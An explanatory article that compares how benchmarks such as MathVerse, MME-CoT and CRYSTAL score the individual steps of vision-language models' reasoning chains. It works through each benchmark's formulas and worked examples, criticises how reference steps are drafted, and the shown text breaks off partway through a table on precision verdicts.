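# Scoring visual reasoning chains by their key steps: extraction, matching and what the scores measure

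## Why score the steps as well as the answer

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. When asked a question about a picture, it usually writes out some reasoning before its answer. Researchers call this text a reasoning chain, or chain of thought. In key-step scoring, an evaluator picks out the steps that matter for reaching the answer, judges them one by one or compares them with a list prepared in advance, and gives the chain a score.

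*MME-CoT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,130 questions with a procedure for scoring what models write. The paper illustrates it with a short chain from Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, about a geometry diagram. The image shows two triangles, ABC and DEF, and the question asks for the length of side DE. The model wrote that the triangles are similar and that their sides are therefore proportional. It set DE/AB equal to EF/BC, put in EF = 3, BC = 15 and AB = 45, simplified the right side to 1/5, and arrived at DE = 9, option D.

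Evaluators sort the steps in a visual reasoning chain by where their information comes from. A visual step states what the image shows, such as that BC is 15 units long. An inference step draws a conclusion from earlier information, such as using the proportion to get DE = 9. A background step restates the question or brings in outside knowledge, and Jiang and colleagues leave these steps out of the score. The sorting is not always consistent. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that sorted the steps for them, classified the sentence with the three given lengths as background, although the benchmark lists those lengths as information to read from the image.

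### What a mark on the final answer hides

A model can reach the right answer by wrong steps. *Beyond Final Answers* (Barrios and Jin, 2026), which introduced the CRYSTAL benchmark, opens with a picture of three Xbox consoles and the question of which is the smallest. LLaVA-v1.6-7B correctly chose the middle console, but its reasoning described that console as larger than the others. An accuracy score gives full credit for this answer. The model's steps scored 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 when Barrios and Jin compared them with reference steps for the question.

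*MATHVERSE* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of maths problems with diagrams, measured how often GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 vision model, gave a right answer with partly or wholly wrong reasoning. This happened on 15.3% of problems in the version with the fullest text. GPT-4V answered about 55% of those problems correctly, so roughly a quarter of its right answers came with flawed reasoning. The figure is now dated, and it comes from GPT-4V marking its own steps. Zhang and colleagues found the model unreliable enough at reading function graphs that they gave it written notes on them.

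Newer models still reach right answers through faulty steps. *Silent Failures in Multimodal Agentic Search* (2026) tests search agents that work with images and text, and rejects right answers if the process contained a fault, such as an invented source or a contradiction between text and image. Gemini 3.1, the most accurate of the four models tested, lost the most, about one in eight of its right answers, and its accuracy fell from 61.3% to 54.0%. GPT-4o's fell only from 22.9% to 22.3%.

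A model can also reach a wrong answer after mostly correct steps. One CRYSTAL question shows a chart and asks in how many years net national savings were above their average. The correct answer is three, but Gemma3-12B answered two. It followed a sound procedure, identifying the axes, estimating the average, reading off yearly values, comparing them and counting. But it estimated the average at 9.5% of national income instead of 6.294%, and read the 2007 value as 13.5% instead of 5.633%. Barrios and Jin report that the chain covered all six reference steps and that six of its eight steps matched the reference, for a combined score of 0.857.

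Barrios and Jin interpret the two unmatched steps as the two misreadings, which is doubtful. Their method pairs each step with at most one reference step, so when a chain has eight steps and the reference has six, at most six can match, even if the chain has no errors. The chain also ends with two more false statements (that savings were above average in 2007 and 2008, and that this makes two years), and neither is marked as an error. They place 23.7% of 95,564 predictions in this group of sound reasoning with a wrong answer. The grouping depends on the same score, so I would treat that share as a rough estimate.

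Scoring the steps also helps to locate faults. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), annotators found a misreading of the image in 42 of 44 chains that ended in a wrong answer. The wrong answers alone would not have revealed these misreadings. The count covers only failures, so it doesn't show how often chains with right answers contain similar misreadings.

### Terms and a small calculation

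A key step is one that someone judges essential for reaching the answer. For the triangle problem, Jiang and colleagues list five: the figure with its lengths, the similarity of the triangles, the proportion, the length 9 with its option D, and the final answer D. A process score of this kind always depends partly on the answer. Here the last two steps are nearly the same, so a model that works out the right length and picks the right option already has two of the five.

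Reference key steps are the key steps listed before any model under test has answered. A judge model is a language model that evaluators prompt to decide whether a step is correct or whether it matches a reference step. Evaluators use its verdicts to compute step precision and step recall. Step precision is the share of the chain's scored steps that the judge accepts. Step recall is the share of the reference key steps that the judge finds in the chain.

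Suppose a chain has five scored steps and the judge accepts four of them, while the reference list has six steps and the judge finds three. Precision is 4/5 = 0.80 and recall is 3/6 = 0.50. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is

$$F1 = \frac{2 \times 0.80 \times 0.50}{0.80 + 0.50} \approx 0.62$$

The ordinary average would be 0.65. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower value, and the gap between the two means widens as precision and recall differ more. Using both precision and recall prevents a model from scoring high just by making one safe remark, which could give perfect precision, or by writing down everything it can think of, which could give high recall.

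The number of accepted steps (four) can differ from the number of listed steps found (three) because MME-CoT's judge also accepts correct steps that aren't on the list. Such a step raises precision but doesn't change recall. CRYSTAL gives no credit for these steps. It uses a single count of matched pairs to calculate both precision and recall, so four matches in this example would give a recall of 4/6 and an F1 of about 0.73.

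A chain with one true and relevant step, scored against twelve reference steps, has a precision of 1, a recall of 1/12 and an F1 of 0.15, the same as the consoles' score. That score measures how little of the reference list the chain covered and does not, by itself, reflect the contradiction about which console is larger.

### The decisions behind a score

Evaluators were checking texts against lists of content units before vision-language models existed. *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees, 2003) describes a trial in which assessors listed the "information nuggets" that belong in an answer to a question such as who Christopher Reeve is, then marked which nuggets each response contained. Recall was easy to compute, but precision was not, because counting every concept in a response was impractical. Voorhees used the response's length as a crude substitute. The Pyramid protocol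 of 2004, as described in *QAPyramid* (2024), is a similar method for evaluating summaries. Experts extract small units of content from a reference summary, and annotators judge whether each unit is present in a system's summary, though what counts as one unit was still ambiguous twenty years later.

Scoring a reasoning chain raises that difficulty again, along with some others. The evaluator has to decide whether to prepare references, how to divide the chain into steps, how to judge whether a step is correct or matches a reference, and how to combine the verdicts. Each choice can change the score. In the triangle chain, GPT-4o counted "DE = 45/5", "DE = 9" and the closing statement of the answer as three separate inference steps, for a total of eight scored steps. Another evaluator might count those three as one and get six. The judge accepted every step, so precision is 1 either way, but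 a single error elsewhere in the chain would have lowered it by 1/8 with eight steps and by 1/6 with six.

The three schemes introduced so far settle these questions differently:

| Scheme | Prepared in advance | Who divides the chain | Who or what checks the steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVerse (Zhang and colleagues) | The correct answer, no reference steps | GPT-4, which extracts the key steps | GPT-4V, which marks each step right or wrong | One score mixing steps and final answer |
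| MME-CoT (Jiang and colleagues) | Key steps from human annotators, who worked with GPT-4o drafts | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Precision, recall, F1 |
| CRYSTAL (Barrios and Jin) | Steps from four models, checked by a fifth model and a person | The model under test, which has to write its steps as a list | A sentence encoder, which measures similarity of meaning | Precision, recall, F1, and a variant for order |

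### With and without reference steps

The choices in the first column make the largest difference. They are easy to overlook because MathVerse and MME-CoT, which share several authors, both use the term "key step". In MathVerse, GPT-4 extracts the key steps from the chain under test, so every model gets its own list for every problem. MME-CoT instead uses a fixed list and checks whether the chain contains each step on it.

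Zhang and colleagues did without references because a maths problem can have several solutions and models reason at different lengths and in different styles, so scoring against a rigid template would penalise valid work. During extraction, they also withheld the question, the diagram and the correct answer from GPT-4 so that it would report what the chain contained instead of solving the problem itself. The judge received all three afterwards.

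A year later, Jiang and colleagues objected to judging without a worked solution. They argued that many visual problems are too hard for the judge to solve, so it should not grade reasoning about them. Such a judge also checks only whether each step is valid, and a valid step can be useless. Because a problem can have several solutions, they required annotators to write out every possible method and calculated recall against the one that best fits the chain. This helps only as far as the annotators' list is complete. Barrios and Jin concede that their own references may not capture all valid paths.

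Other benchmarks from 2026 also compare chains with reference steps, but they use them in different ways. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026), which introduced the StepSTEM benchmark, keeps separate textual and visual reference steps and ties the visual ones to marked regions of the image. It scores the alignment of individual steps separately from how much of the essential content the whole chain covers, so that a valid alternative derivation can still earn credit. Like MME-CoT, *AdaptMMBench* (2026) uses a judge model, here GPT-5, to look for key steps supplied by human annotators, but its coverage score measures how far along the solution a chain gets and does not penalise skipped or compressed steps.

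The two designs differ most visibly in how they score skipped steps. On one geometry problem in CRYSTAL, Qwen3-VL-32B answered correctly, and every step it wrote matched a reference. But it covered only 6 of the 31 reference steps, because it calculated the answer and left out the midpoints, the diagonals and the proofs of congruence. Its recall was 0.194 and its F1 0.324. If those six steps are as correct as the matching suggests, a judge working without references would find no errors and give the chain full marks. Barrios and Jin treat the omissions as a reasoning failure, which may well be too strict for a problem that asks for the length of a side and not for a proof.

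## Scoring steps taken from the model's own output: MathVerse

MathVerse uses two prompts, one to extract the steps from a model's output and one to score them. Zhang and colleagues then combine the step scores with the final answer's score into one number, CoT-E.

### Listing the steps

MathVerse instructs the model under test to reason first and then give a final value or option letter. It sends the output to a text-only version of GPT-4, which has to list the "key solution steps" if the output is a worked solution, or just repeat the output if it is a single answer. Zhang and colleagues use "key steps" to mean important computed results, things identified in the diagram and critical inferences. GPT-4's prompt doesn't say this, so GPT-4 has to infer what a key step is from a worked example.

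Withholding the question at this stage keeps GPT-4 from solving the problem itself and correcting faulty steps as it copies them. But without the question, GPT-4 can't determine which steps are essential to the problem, so it picks those that look important in the text.

In one published example, GPT-4V had to read from a graph where a function increases and where it decreases. GPT-4 extracted eight steps from GPT-4V's output, and only two were later judged correct: the plan to look at the slope of the curve and a note that the turning points were estimates. The output scored 0.175 for these two steps, although neither identified where the function increases or decreases.

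MathVerse extracts a new list of steps from each output instead of using a fixed template, so that valid alternative solutions don't lose marks. The share of correct steps is therefore calculated over a different list each time, and the length of that list varies even for one model on one problem. GPT-4V answered three versions of the function question, which differed in how much information was in the text and how much was in the image, and GPT-4 extracted eight, eight and seven steps from its answers.

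### Marking the steps and weighting the answer

GPT-4V receives the extracted steps together with the question, the diagram and the correct answer, plus the written notes on the graph for function problems. It gives a step 1 if the logic, the reading of the diagram and the arithmetic are all correct, and 0 otherwise. It averages these marks itself, then compares the model's final answer with the correct one and gives that a 1 or a 0 as well. The score is

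$$\text{Score} = 0.7 \times \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i + 0.3 \times a$$

where N is the number of extracted steps, s_i is the mark for step i and a is the mark for the final answer. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.7 to stress the reasoning.

In another MathVerse example, the task is to find AE² + CE² in a figure with a circle of radius 1. In the version with the measurements in the diagram, GPT-4V answered 4 instead of the correct 2. GPT-4 extracted five steps and the judge accepted three, so the score was 0.7 × 3/5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.42. A five-step solution with four correct steps and a correct answer would get 0.7 × 4/5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.86.

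These two cases can differ in the final answer alone. The fifth step in the circle example is the statement of the answer, so if GPT-4V had got only that right, its score would have risen from 0.42 to 0.86. The answer counts twice, once as a step and once on its own. Whenever it is among the N steps, its real weight is

$$0.3 + \frac{0.7}{N}$$

MathVerse nominally gives the steps 70% of the score and the final answer 30%, but it also counts the final answer as one of the extracted steps. The answer therefore carries more than 30% of the weight, especially in short solutions. Its total weight is 0.65 with two steps, 0.44 with five and 0.37 with ten.

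When N = 1, the answer's weight is 1. The judge's prompt specifies that if the output contains only a single step or answer, the step average and the answer mark are the same. A correct answer with no reasoning shown therefore scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.0, the same as a flawless worked solution and more than the 0.86 for one with a single slip.

Models sometimes give only an answer, despite the instruction to reason first. On a problem about the height of a tower, the open model SPHINX-MoE wrote only that the height was 30. The correct answer was 12, so it scored 0. LLaVA-NeXT, another open model, wrote six steps about shadows and angles of light and gave the height as 30 centimetres. It scored 0.2, because the judge accepted two of its steps. Showing steps can therefore raise the score of a model that is likely to be wrong, but each step can lower the score of a model that is confident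 of its answer.

Since one number covers both the steps and the answer, very different outputs can get the same score. For example, two seven-step solutions whose last step is the answer can both score 0.60. If only the answer is wrong, the score is 0.7 × 6/7 = 0.60. If the answer and two other steps are right and the remaining four are wrong, the score is 0.7 × 3/7 + 0.3 = 0.60. Judging whether a model reasons well therefore requires looking at the step and answer scores separately.

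The marks in the circle example are also hard to defend. The judge, GPT-4V, accepted the steps AE² = 2 and CE² = 2, then rejected the step that adds them to get 4. The addition is right, but the correct total is 2, so at least one of the accepted steps must be false. GPT-4V was given the correct answer and may have worked backwards from it, rejecting the steps that stated a wrong total and accepting those that led to it. The prompt also has no rule for a step that follows correctly from an earlier mistake.

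### The results of 2024

Zhang and colleagues tested the models on a subset of 788 problems. Annotators had prepared each problem in six versions that gradually move information from the text into the diagram. The overall score is the average over the five versions that include an image. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues also reported plain accuracy, which counts only the final answer, as extracted by GPT-4.

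The last column gives a rough estimate of the average mark for the steps alone, calculated by subtracting 0.3 times the published accuracy from the published score and dividing the result by 0.7.

| Model | CoT-E | Accuracy | Implied step average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 54.4 | 39.4 | 60.8 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.2 | 25.3 | 42.3 |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 25.9 | 16.5 | 29.9 |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 21.3 | 11.8 | 25.4 |
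| G-LLaVA | 15.7 | 16.6 | 15.3 |

The gap for GPT-4V is 15.0 points in the table, but the paper's text gives 16.1 and also differs from the table on several other models. Zhang and colleagues read such gaps as evidence of many correct intermediate steps behind wrong answers. This is true, but some of those steps are easy to produce. When SPHINX-MoE had to find a diagonal in a prism, it got credit for two steps out of six, one proposing to use the Pythagorean theorem and the other stating it.

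The choice of measure changes the ranking of the models. G-LLaVA, which its developers had tuned on 170,000 geometry problems, was level with InternLM-XComposer2 on accuracy but ten points behind on CoT-E. It also scored higher than Qwen-VL-Plus on accuracy but lower on CoT-E. The averages are not enough to tell whether G-LLaVA's steps were worse than its answers or whether it wrote few steps. Under the bare-answer rule, a model that only states answers gets the same score on both measures.

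On the text-dominant version, which has the fullest text, GPT-4 without any image got a CoT-E of 63.4 and an accuracy of 46.5. GPT-4V, which saw the diagrams, got 63.1 and 54.7. Seeing the diagrams therefore went with eight more points of accuracy but no gain in the step-based score. CoT-E also changed less when information moved into the image. Between the text-dominant version and the one that puts the whole question in the image, GPT-4V's accuracy fell by 23.1 points, to 31.6, and its CoT-E fell by 12.8. General remarks about method can stay correct when a model misreads the figure, which would explain some of the difference.

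These scores have no human baseline because the ten students who took the test gave only answers, not reasoning steps. Their accuracy was 64.9%.

The same marks also determine the 15.3% figure for text-dominant problems that GPT-4V answered correctly with flawed reasoning. One example is its other attempt at the circle problem, which scored 0.70 and reached the correct value of 2 after arguing that the length OD must be zero. The judge can inflate the 15.3% by rejecting sound steps or lower it by accepting false ones. The figure is also too low to the extent that correct answers rest on steps the model never wrote down.

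### Steps that are missing

The second prompt covers only the steps on the list, so leaving out an essential step doesn't lower the score. In the triangle problem from MME-CoT, the model has to find the length of DE. A solution might state that the triangles are similar, set up the proportion, calculate 9 and choose option D. If all four steps are correct, it scores 1.0. A solution that starts with the proportion and never mentions similarity has three correct steps out of three, so it also scores 1.0, even though nothing in it justifies the proportion.

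Leaving out a doubtful step can raise the score. The solution with four correct steps out of five gets 0.86, and the same solution without the faulty step gets 1.0. GPT-4 may also miss a faulty step during extraction, which would have the same effect, and no later stage would catch the omission.

GPT-4V, the judge, could in principle mark a step as wrong because its justification is missing, since it has the question and the diagram and is prompted to check the logic. But it isn't prompted to consider what a full solution would need, and the formula has no term for anything left out. MathVerse's step average is therefore a measure of precision, with no accompanying measure of recall.

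### Accuracy takes over

Papers and tools that use MathVerse now mostly report accuracy. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) trains a model to judge individual steps but reports only accuracy for MathVerse in its main comparison. *R1 Onevision* (2025), whose reasoning model appears in that comparison, describes a grader that takes only the final choice or value from the chain of thought. According to its documentation, the evaluation toolkit EvalScope uses accuracy as the primary metric for MathVerse and uses a language model only to check answers.

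LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark scores, listed ByteDance's Seed2.1-Pro at 89.7 in October 2026 on the version of MathVerse with the whole question in the image. This score is Pass@1, the share of problems solved at the first attempt, so it is comparable to GPT-4V's 2024 accuracy of 31.6, not its CoT-E of 50.3.

The two measures are easy to confuse. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* lists Gemini-1.5-Pro in its comparison with an accuracy of 35.3 on MathVerse. Zhang and colleagues published the same number as the CoT-E score of the older Gemini-Pro, whose accuracy was 23.5. The figure looks like a copying error, which would make Gemini look better than it should against models listed with their actual accuracy.

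*MathFlow* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) is an exception because it reports both CoT-E and accuracy for MathVerse. Its system, which uses a separate model to read the diagram, raises GPT-4V's accuracy by 4.4 points and its CoT-E by 2.3.

### Two revisions: SciVerse and MathFlow

*SciVerse* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark covering physics, chemistry and biology, also scores a model's own steps but leaves the final answer out of the formula. Its team overlaps with that of MathVerse. GPT-4o breaks each output into the "smallest possible steps" and labels each one as knowledge review, such as recalling a law of motion, or logical deduction, such as a calculation. It then marks each step 0 or 1. SciVerse averages the marks for each kind separately and takes the mean of the two averages, so each kind counts for half the score however many steps it has.

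Scoring knowledge steps and deductions separately shows a difference that a single average, as in MathVerse, would hide. On the version that supplies the most background knowledge, GPT-4o scored 84.6 for knowledge steps and 57.0 for deductions, and its accuracy was 55.3. Nearly all of the gap between its step scores and its accuracy therefore came from recalling knowledge. The prompt also requires recalled knowledge to be accurate, relevant and sufficient, which should exclude some of the recitation that MathVerse rewards, but it still applies only to steps that the model wrote.

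Across all versions, GPT-4o reached a step score of 66.7 and an accuracy of 54.0. Guo and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, explain such gaps by noting that a model can take correct steps and still give a wrong answer. The comparison is weaker here because the model had to reason step by step for the step score but answer directly for accuracy. Part of the gap may therefore come from the change of prompt, and only counting the correct answers in the step-by-step outputs could show how much.

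MathFlow changes the procedure more radically. Chen and colleagues object that GPT's extraction varies and adds noise before any marking begins. For their own benchmark, FlowVerse, experts write a solution to each problem and divide it into steps. The model under test then attempts the problem several times, first without help and then with more and more of the expert's steps in the prompt. The score is

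$$\text{Score} = 0.8 \times \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{Score}_i + 0.2 \times \text{Score}_0$$

where Score_0 is the result without help and Score_i the result with the steps up to number i. Suppose each result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the expert solution has four steps. A model that succeeds only once it has seen three of them gets 0.8 × 2/4 = 0.40.

This removes the extraction problem, but the score now measures how much help a model needs to finish a solution rather than whether the steps it writes are right. On the same reading of the formula, a model that fails every problem unaided but succeeds with any hint would score 0.8. The later hints may also nearly reveal the answer.

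Chen and colleagues applied both methods five times to the original FlowVerse problems and found theirs more stable, partly because a fixed set of expert steps can't vary from run to run. The experts wrote several solutions where a problem allowed more than one, which partly addresses the objection to a rigid template but requires more annotation.

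## Writing the reference key steps

Jiang and colleagues define the key steps in MME-CoT as those that must be done to reach the correct answer. An annotator can test a step by deleting it and checking whether the remaining steps still lead to the answer. The result depends on whether "lead to" means reaching the answer or also justifying it, which usually takes more steps. In the triangle problem, a solver can reach DE = 9 without stating that the triangles are similar, but needs that step to justify the proportion. The MME-CoT list includes it.

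### Trimming one draft or pooling several

GPT-4o first drafted an explanation of the answer and a description of the image for each of the 837 reasoning questions in MME-CoT. Jiang and colleagues gave the model the correct answer with the question because this made its explanations more accurate. Human annotators then wrote the key steps using the draft, or worked out their own solution where the draft was unusable. They cut each step to its simplest form and kept only core conclusions and descriptions of relevant parts of the image. This produced 3,865 key steps, about 4.6 per question, of which 2,667 are inference steps (including the final answers) and 1,198 are visual steps.

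The annotators also corrected 1,579 reference captions for the images. The judge can use these to accept a true description that isn't a key step, so the list of key steps can stay short without lowering precision.

Barrios and Jin also aim for minimal steps, but the reference lists for CRYSTAL's 6,372 questions average 11.6 steps and range from 3 to 42. They produce the lists in four phases.

In phase 1, four open models (Qwen2.5-VL-72B, InternVL3-76B, Gemma3-27B and Llama-4-Maverick) independently write steps from the image, the question and the correct answer. The published prompt is for photographs of everyday scenes. It asks for a short list of evidence that justifies the answer, but gives 15–20 items as the typical length.

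Phase 2 removes duplicates. A sentence encoder turns each candidate step into a vector, and a program links any two steps whose cosine similarity is above a threshold. Steps joined by a chain of links form a cluster, even if the two ends of the chain have little in common. The program keeps one step from each cluster C_k, the one whose wording is closest on average to the others:

$$x_k^{*} = \arg\min_{x \in C_k} \frac{1}{|C_k|} \sum_{y \in C_k} \bigl(1 - \mathrm{sim}(x, y)\bigr)$$

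It then puts the remaining steps in order. In one published example, 48 candidate steps shrink to 8. Barrios and Jin give the threshold as 0.45 in their description of the method but as 0.70 in the caption to this example. A higher threshold merges fewer steps and leaves a longer list.

In phase 3, a fifth model, Molmo-72B, checks the list of steps for contradictions, unexplained jumps, claims that the image doesn't support, and steps that don't lead to the correct answer. A list that fails this check goes back to phase 1. In phase 4, a trained annotator checks for the same four problems and can edit the steps or reject the list. Fewer than 5% of questions need another round.

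None of these checks tests whether a step is necessary. Phase 2 removes paraphrases, but a true, irrelevant remark can still pass all four phases. The procedure Barrios and Jin describe keeps a step from every cluster, including clusters to which only one model contributed. They compare the clustering to a vote among the models, but a vote would drop steps with too little support.

The checks can also miss larger faults. One question describes an experiment that compares a snowboard's speed with and without wax, and asks what the experiment can test. The reference steps reject option B, about thin and thick layers of wax, and support option A, about wax or no wax, but the listed correct answer is B. The steps seem right and the answer seems wrong, and a consistency check should have caught the conflict between them.

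### What the answer needs and what the list contains

Another CRYSTAL question shows a food web and asks which organism contains matter from lichen. The answer is the mushroom. The reference list has 15 steps, and Barrios and Jin print six of them:

| Reference step | Could a solver reach the answer without it? |
|---|---|
| The food web shows energy flow | Yes, the question is about matter |
| Arrows show the direction of matter transfer | No, the direction shows which organism takes in the other's matter |
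| Lichen is at the bottom level | Yes |
| An arrow goes from lichen to mushroom | No |
| The mushroom consumes lichen matter | Yes, the next step makes it redundant |
| The mushroom contains lichen matter | No, this is the answer |

Three of the six are enough. If a model writes only those three steps, its recall is 1 against a list of just those steps, but at most 3/15 = 0.20 against the full list, because CRYSTAL matches each step of the chain to at most one reference step. Even with perfect precision, its F1 against the full list is 0.33.

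Suppose another model writes only the first three steps in the table and never says which organism contains the matter. It also gets 3/15 on the full list, but 1/3 on the short one. The full list therefore gives the same score to a complete solution and to some general remarks about food webs.

Padding, such as steps that only restate the question, can take up most of a reference list. In one CRYSTAL puzzle, the solver has to follow Anna's turns on a map and say what she finds at the next crossing. CRYSTAL prints ten of the 12 reference steps, and all ten restate the question, including one that says the answer is multiple choice. At most two steps can be about following the route. MME-CoT would class the ten as background and leave them out. The number of reference steps is also the main factor in CRYSTAL's difficulty rating, so padding can raise a question's rating.

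Short lists have a different weakness, because each step makes up more of the score. With 4.6 steps, the average in MME-CoT, the final answer accounts for about 22% of recall, so a lucky guess raises the score noticeably. With 11.6 steps, it accounts for about 9%. A single error by the judge also changes the score more when the list is short.

Barrios and Jin reject the objection that their lists are too long, partly because Gemini 2.5 Flash covers 76.5% of the reference steps. But Gemini wrote 17.1 steps per question to do so. A model can cover most of a long list by writing a lot, so this coverage doesn't show that the answer requires those steps. Barrios and Jin also point out that models with short chains write steps that nearly always match the list, but this would be equally true if the list contained the necessary steps and many unnecessary ones.

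### Several solutions and known answers

A step that is essential to one solution may not be needed in another. MME-CoT keeps a separate list of key steps for each solution method, but CRYSTAL has one list per question. If CRYSTAL's four drafting models solve a problem in different ways, the clustering can put steps from all of their solutions on the same list.

For example, suppose two methods take five steps each and share two of them. The pooled list has eight steps, so a model that carries out either method in full gets a recall of 5/8 ≈ 0.63. With separate lists, it would get 1. Pooling reduces the risk of leaving out a valid method, but it lowers a chain's recall for omitting steps that belong only to the other methods.

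Drafting from a known answer causes other problems. A model that has the answer can collect evidence for it without working out how to reach that answer. One CRYSTAL question asks how many bars are at the fourth tick of a chart. The seventh of its eight reference steps is to "validate that the counted total (3) matches the expected answer value". A model under test can't carry out this step because it doesn't have the expected value. The step still passed both the automated and the human check.

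Other steps written this way are possible but unnatural. A question about whether a knife is lying flat has ten reference steps, including that no stand holds the knife upright and that no gap is visible under the blade. These points reasonably support the answer "flat", but a person looking at the photograph would hardly need them.

The reference steps can also reflect the drafting model's style, such as how finely it divides an argument and which details it mentions, and this could favour the same model when it is tested. GPT-4o, which drafted the explanations for MME-CoT, had the highest recall in that benchmark, ahead of two models that answered slightly more reasoning questions correctly. Jiang and colleagues suggest that those two models, which write long chains, sometimes skip steps. The similarity between GPT-4o's answers and its own drafts could explain the result equally well.

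*M3CoTBench*, a benchmark of medical images by a different team, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), shows the same pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro helped draft the reference steps and had the highest recall of the models tested, 70.1%. It also had the highest accuracy when reasoning step by step, so it may simply have been the best model. In CRYSTAL, GPT-5-mini had no part in the drafting and still got the highest F1, which makes a strong bias towards the drafting models less likely there. The four drafting models could still share a tendency to write long lists, which would affect every model's score.

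### Medical images and video

MME-CoT excludes questions that need specialist knowledge, but M3CoTBench has 1,079 medical questions. Its team first interviewed clinicians, radiologists and sonographers from five hospitals. Most said they identify the type of examination, look for key features, draw a conclusion, and then consider matters such as causes or treatment. The team used these four steps as a template. A question about the type of examination needs only two steps, a diagnosis usually needs three, and a question about treatment or causes needs all four.

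GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro fill in the template from the image, the question, the answer and the label in the original dataset, and GPT-4o merges their drafts. A medically trained student corrects the merged draft. GPT-4o then checks the corrected version, and experts in the relevant type of imaging review any step it flags. Finally, the experts read through every question and its steps.

For a scan of a liver, the reference steps are that the image is a CT scan, the liver contains an irregular dark mass, and the likely diagnosis is liver cancer. A model that describes the mass and gives the diagnosis without mentioning CT loses a third of its recall. The M3CoTBench team regards the steps in the template as necessary and sufficient. The interviews are evidence that clinicians work through these steps, but a clinician can recognise a CT scan without writing that down.

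A fixed template can also produce steps of very different sizes. One question shows an X-ray of an enlarged heart and asks which of eight lifestyle measures are advisable. The fourth reference step assesses all eight options, from eating less salt to skipping medication, but counts as one step, just as the step "X-ray" does.

When experts disagreed with a label in a public dataset, the team generally kept the label, although it often found inconsistencies or possible errors in them. Some labels, such as COVID-19 or a particular cancer, may rest on tests or records that the image doesn't show, so the team tried to word these conclusions as the most likely diagnosis. The team reports no figures for agreement between annotators, so it is hard to know how many of the same steps another group of experts would have chosen.

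*VCR-Bench* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides 4,078 reference steps for 1,034 questions about videos, an average of 3.9 per question. Gemini 2.0 drafted the steps and people checked them. The steps are labelled as either perception steps, which record what the video shows, such as actions and the positions of objects, or reasoning steps, which draw conclusions from this. The scoring prompts also require a perception step to give the time of the event and contain no inference, and a reasoning step to contain exactly one new deduction.

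Perception steps make up 68.4% of the key steps in VCR-Bench, while visual steps make up 31% of those in MME-CoT. VCR-Bench has only about 1.2 reasoning steps per question, so a question's reasoning recall often depends on one step.

Some steps don't fit a single label. In a video of a fight in a shop, the last reference step combines an observation, that an umbrella doesn't appear again, with an inference, that it stayed stuck in the door. Whichever label the step gets will be partly wrong.

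Another VCR-Bench question asks where a cat spends the most time. According to the reference steps, the cat lies on a stool until 0:18, walks on the ground until 0:24, then jumps onto a robot's thigh and stays there until the video ends at 1:50. The final step is the conclusion that it spent longest on the robot's lap. The first two steps fail the deletion test, because knowing that the cat spent about 85 of the 110 seconds on the lap is enough to answer the question. But they are useful for finding errors. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave the right answer, but its reasoning placed the cat on the robot's thigh at the start, which contradicts the first reference step.

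| Benchmark | Drafts | Human work | Questions with reference steps | Steps per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME-CoT | GPT-4o | Annotators write the key steps with the draft's help | 837 | 4.6 |
| CRYSTAL | Four open models | An annotator checks and edits the pooled list | 6,372 | 11.6 |
| M3CoTBench | GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro | A student and experts correct the steps | 1,079 | Usually 2 to 4 |
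| VCR-Bench | Gemini 2.0 | People verify the steps | 1,034 | 3.9 |

### When to accept a reference step

These cases suggest some practical rules for anyone writing or checking a list:

1. Delete the step and try to finish the solution from the others. If that works, leave the step out of recall. Test one step at a time and update the list after each deletion, because two steps that say the same thing will each look unnecessary while the other is still there.
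2. Decide beforehand whether the list should contain what a solver needs or what a full justification needs, and apply the same standard to every question.
3. Have someone who doesn't know the answer try to establish the step from the question and the image. This would catch the instruction to compare a count with the expected value, as well as diagnoses that depend on missing records.
4. Make each step a single claim that can be true or false. "The radius is 5" can be checked against a chain more reliably than "identify the radius".
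5. Leave out anything that only repeats the question, and include the final answer once at most.
6. Keep different solutions on separate lists.
7. Put observations that are useful but not essential, such as the cat's first 24 seconds, on a second list. The judge can use it to catch false statements without penalising chains that leave those details out.
8. Have two people select the steps independently for a sample of questions, and publish how often they agree.

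## Matching reference steps with a judge model: MME-CoT

MME-CoT uses GPT-4o to measure recall and precision, with one prompt for each. For recall, GPT-4o checks whether each reference step appears in the model's response. For precision, it divides the response into steps and judges whether each one is correct.

### Recall: looking for each reference step

GPT-4o receives the question, the correct answer, the whole response and the reference steps, and marks each reference step as matched or unmatched. A step matches if the response states the same content or something that directly entails it. All details must agree, including specific values. A response that gives BC as 14 would not match the visual step in the triangle problem, even if its other lengths were correct.

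If a question has several solution methods, Jiang and colleagues calculate the share of matched steps for each method and keep the highest:

$$\text{Recall} = \max_k \frac{|S^k_{\text{matched}}|}{|S^k|}$$

S^k is the list of reference steps for method k. A response that covers three of the four steps in one method and four of the six in another has a recall of 3/4, the higher of the two fractions. Jiang and colleagues also report recall separately for visual and inference steps. For each type, they use only the questions that have reference steps of that type.

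GPT-4o searches the whole response, so it can find a reference step in a restatement of the question or in a line of thought that the evaluated model later drops. One sentence can match several reference steps. The prompt has no rule for a reference step that the evaluated model states and then retracts.

### Precision: judging each step of the response

In the precision prompt, GPT-4o first rewrites the response as a list of steps with one conclusion each. It must keep all the content in order, add no interpretation and avoid duplicates. For an inference step, it writes the premise and conclusion separately, and the conclusion must be new. It treats opening analysis as background and the final answer as an inference. The 40-step limit can truncate a long chain, but the list always includes the step with the answer.

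GPT-4o then gives each step one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | When it applies | Effect on precision |
|---|---|---|
| Match | The step agrees with the annotations or follows directly from them | Counts as correct |
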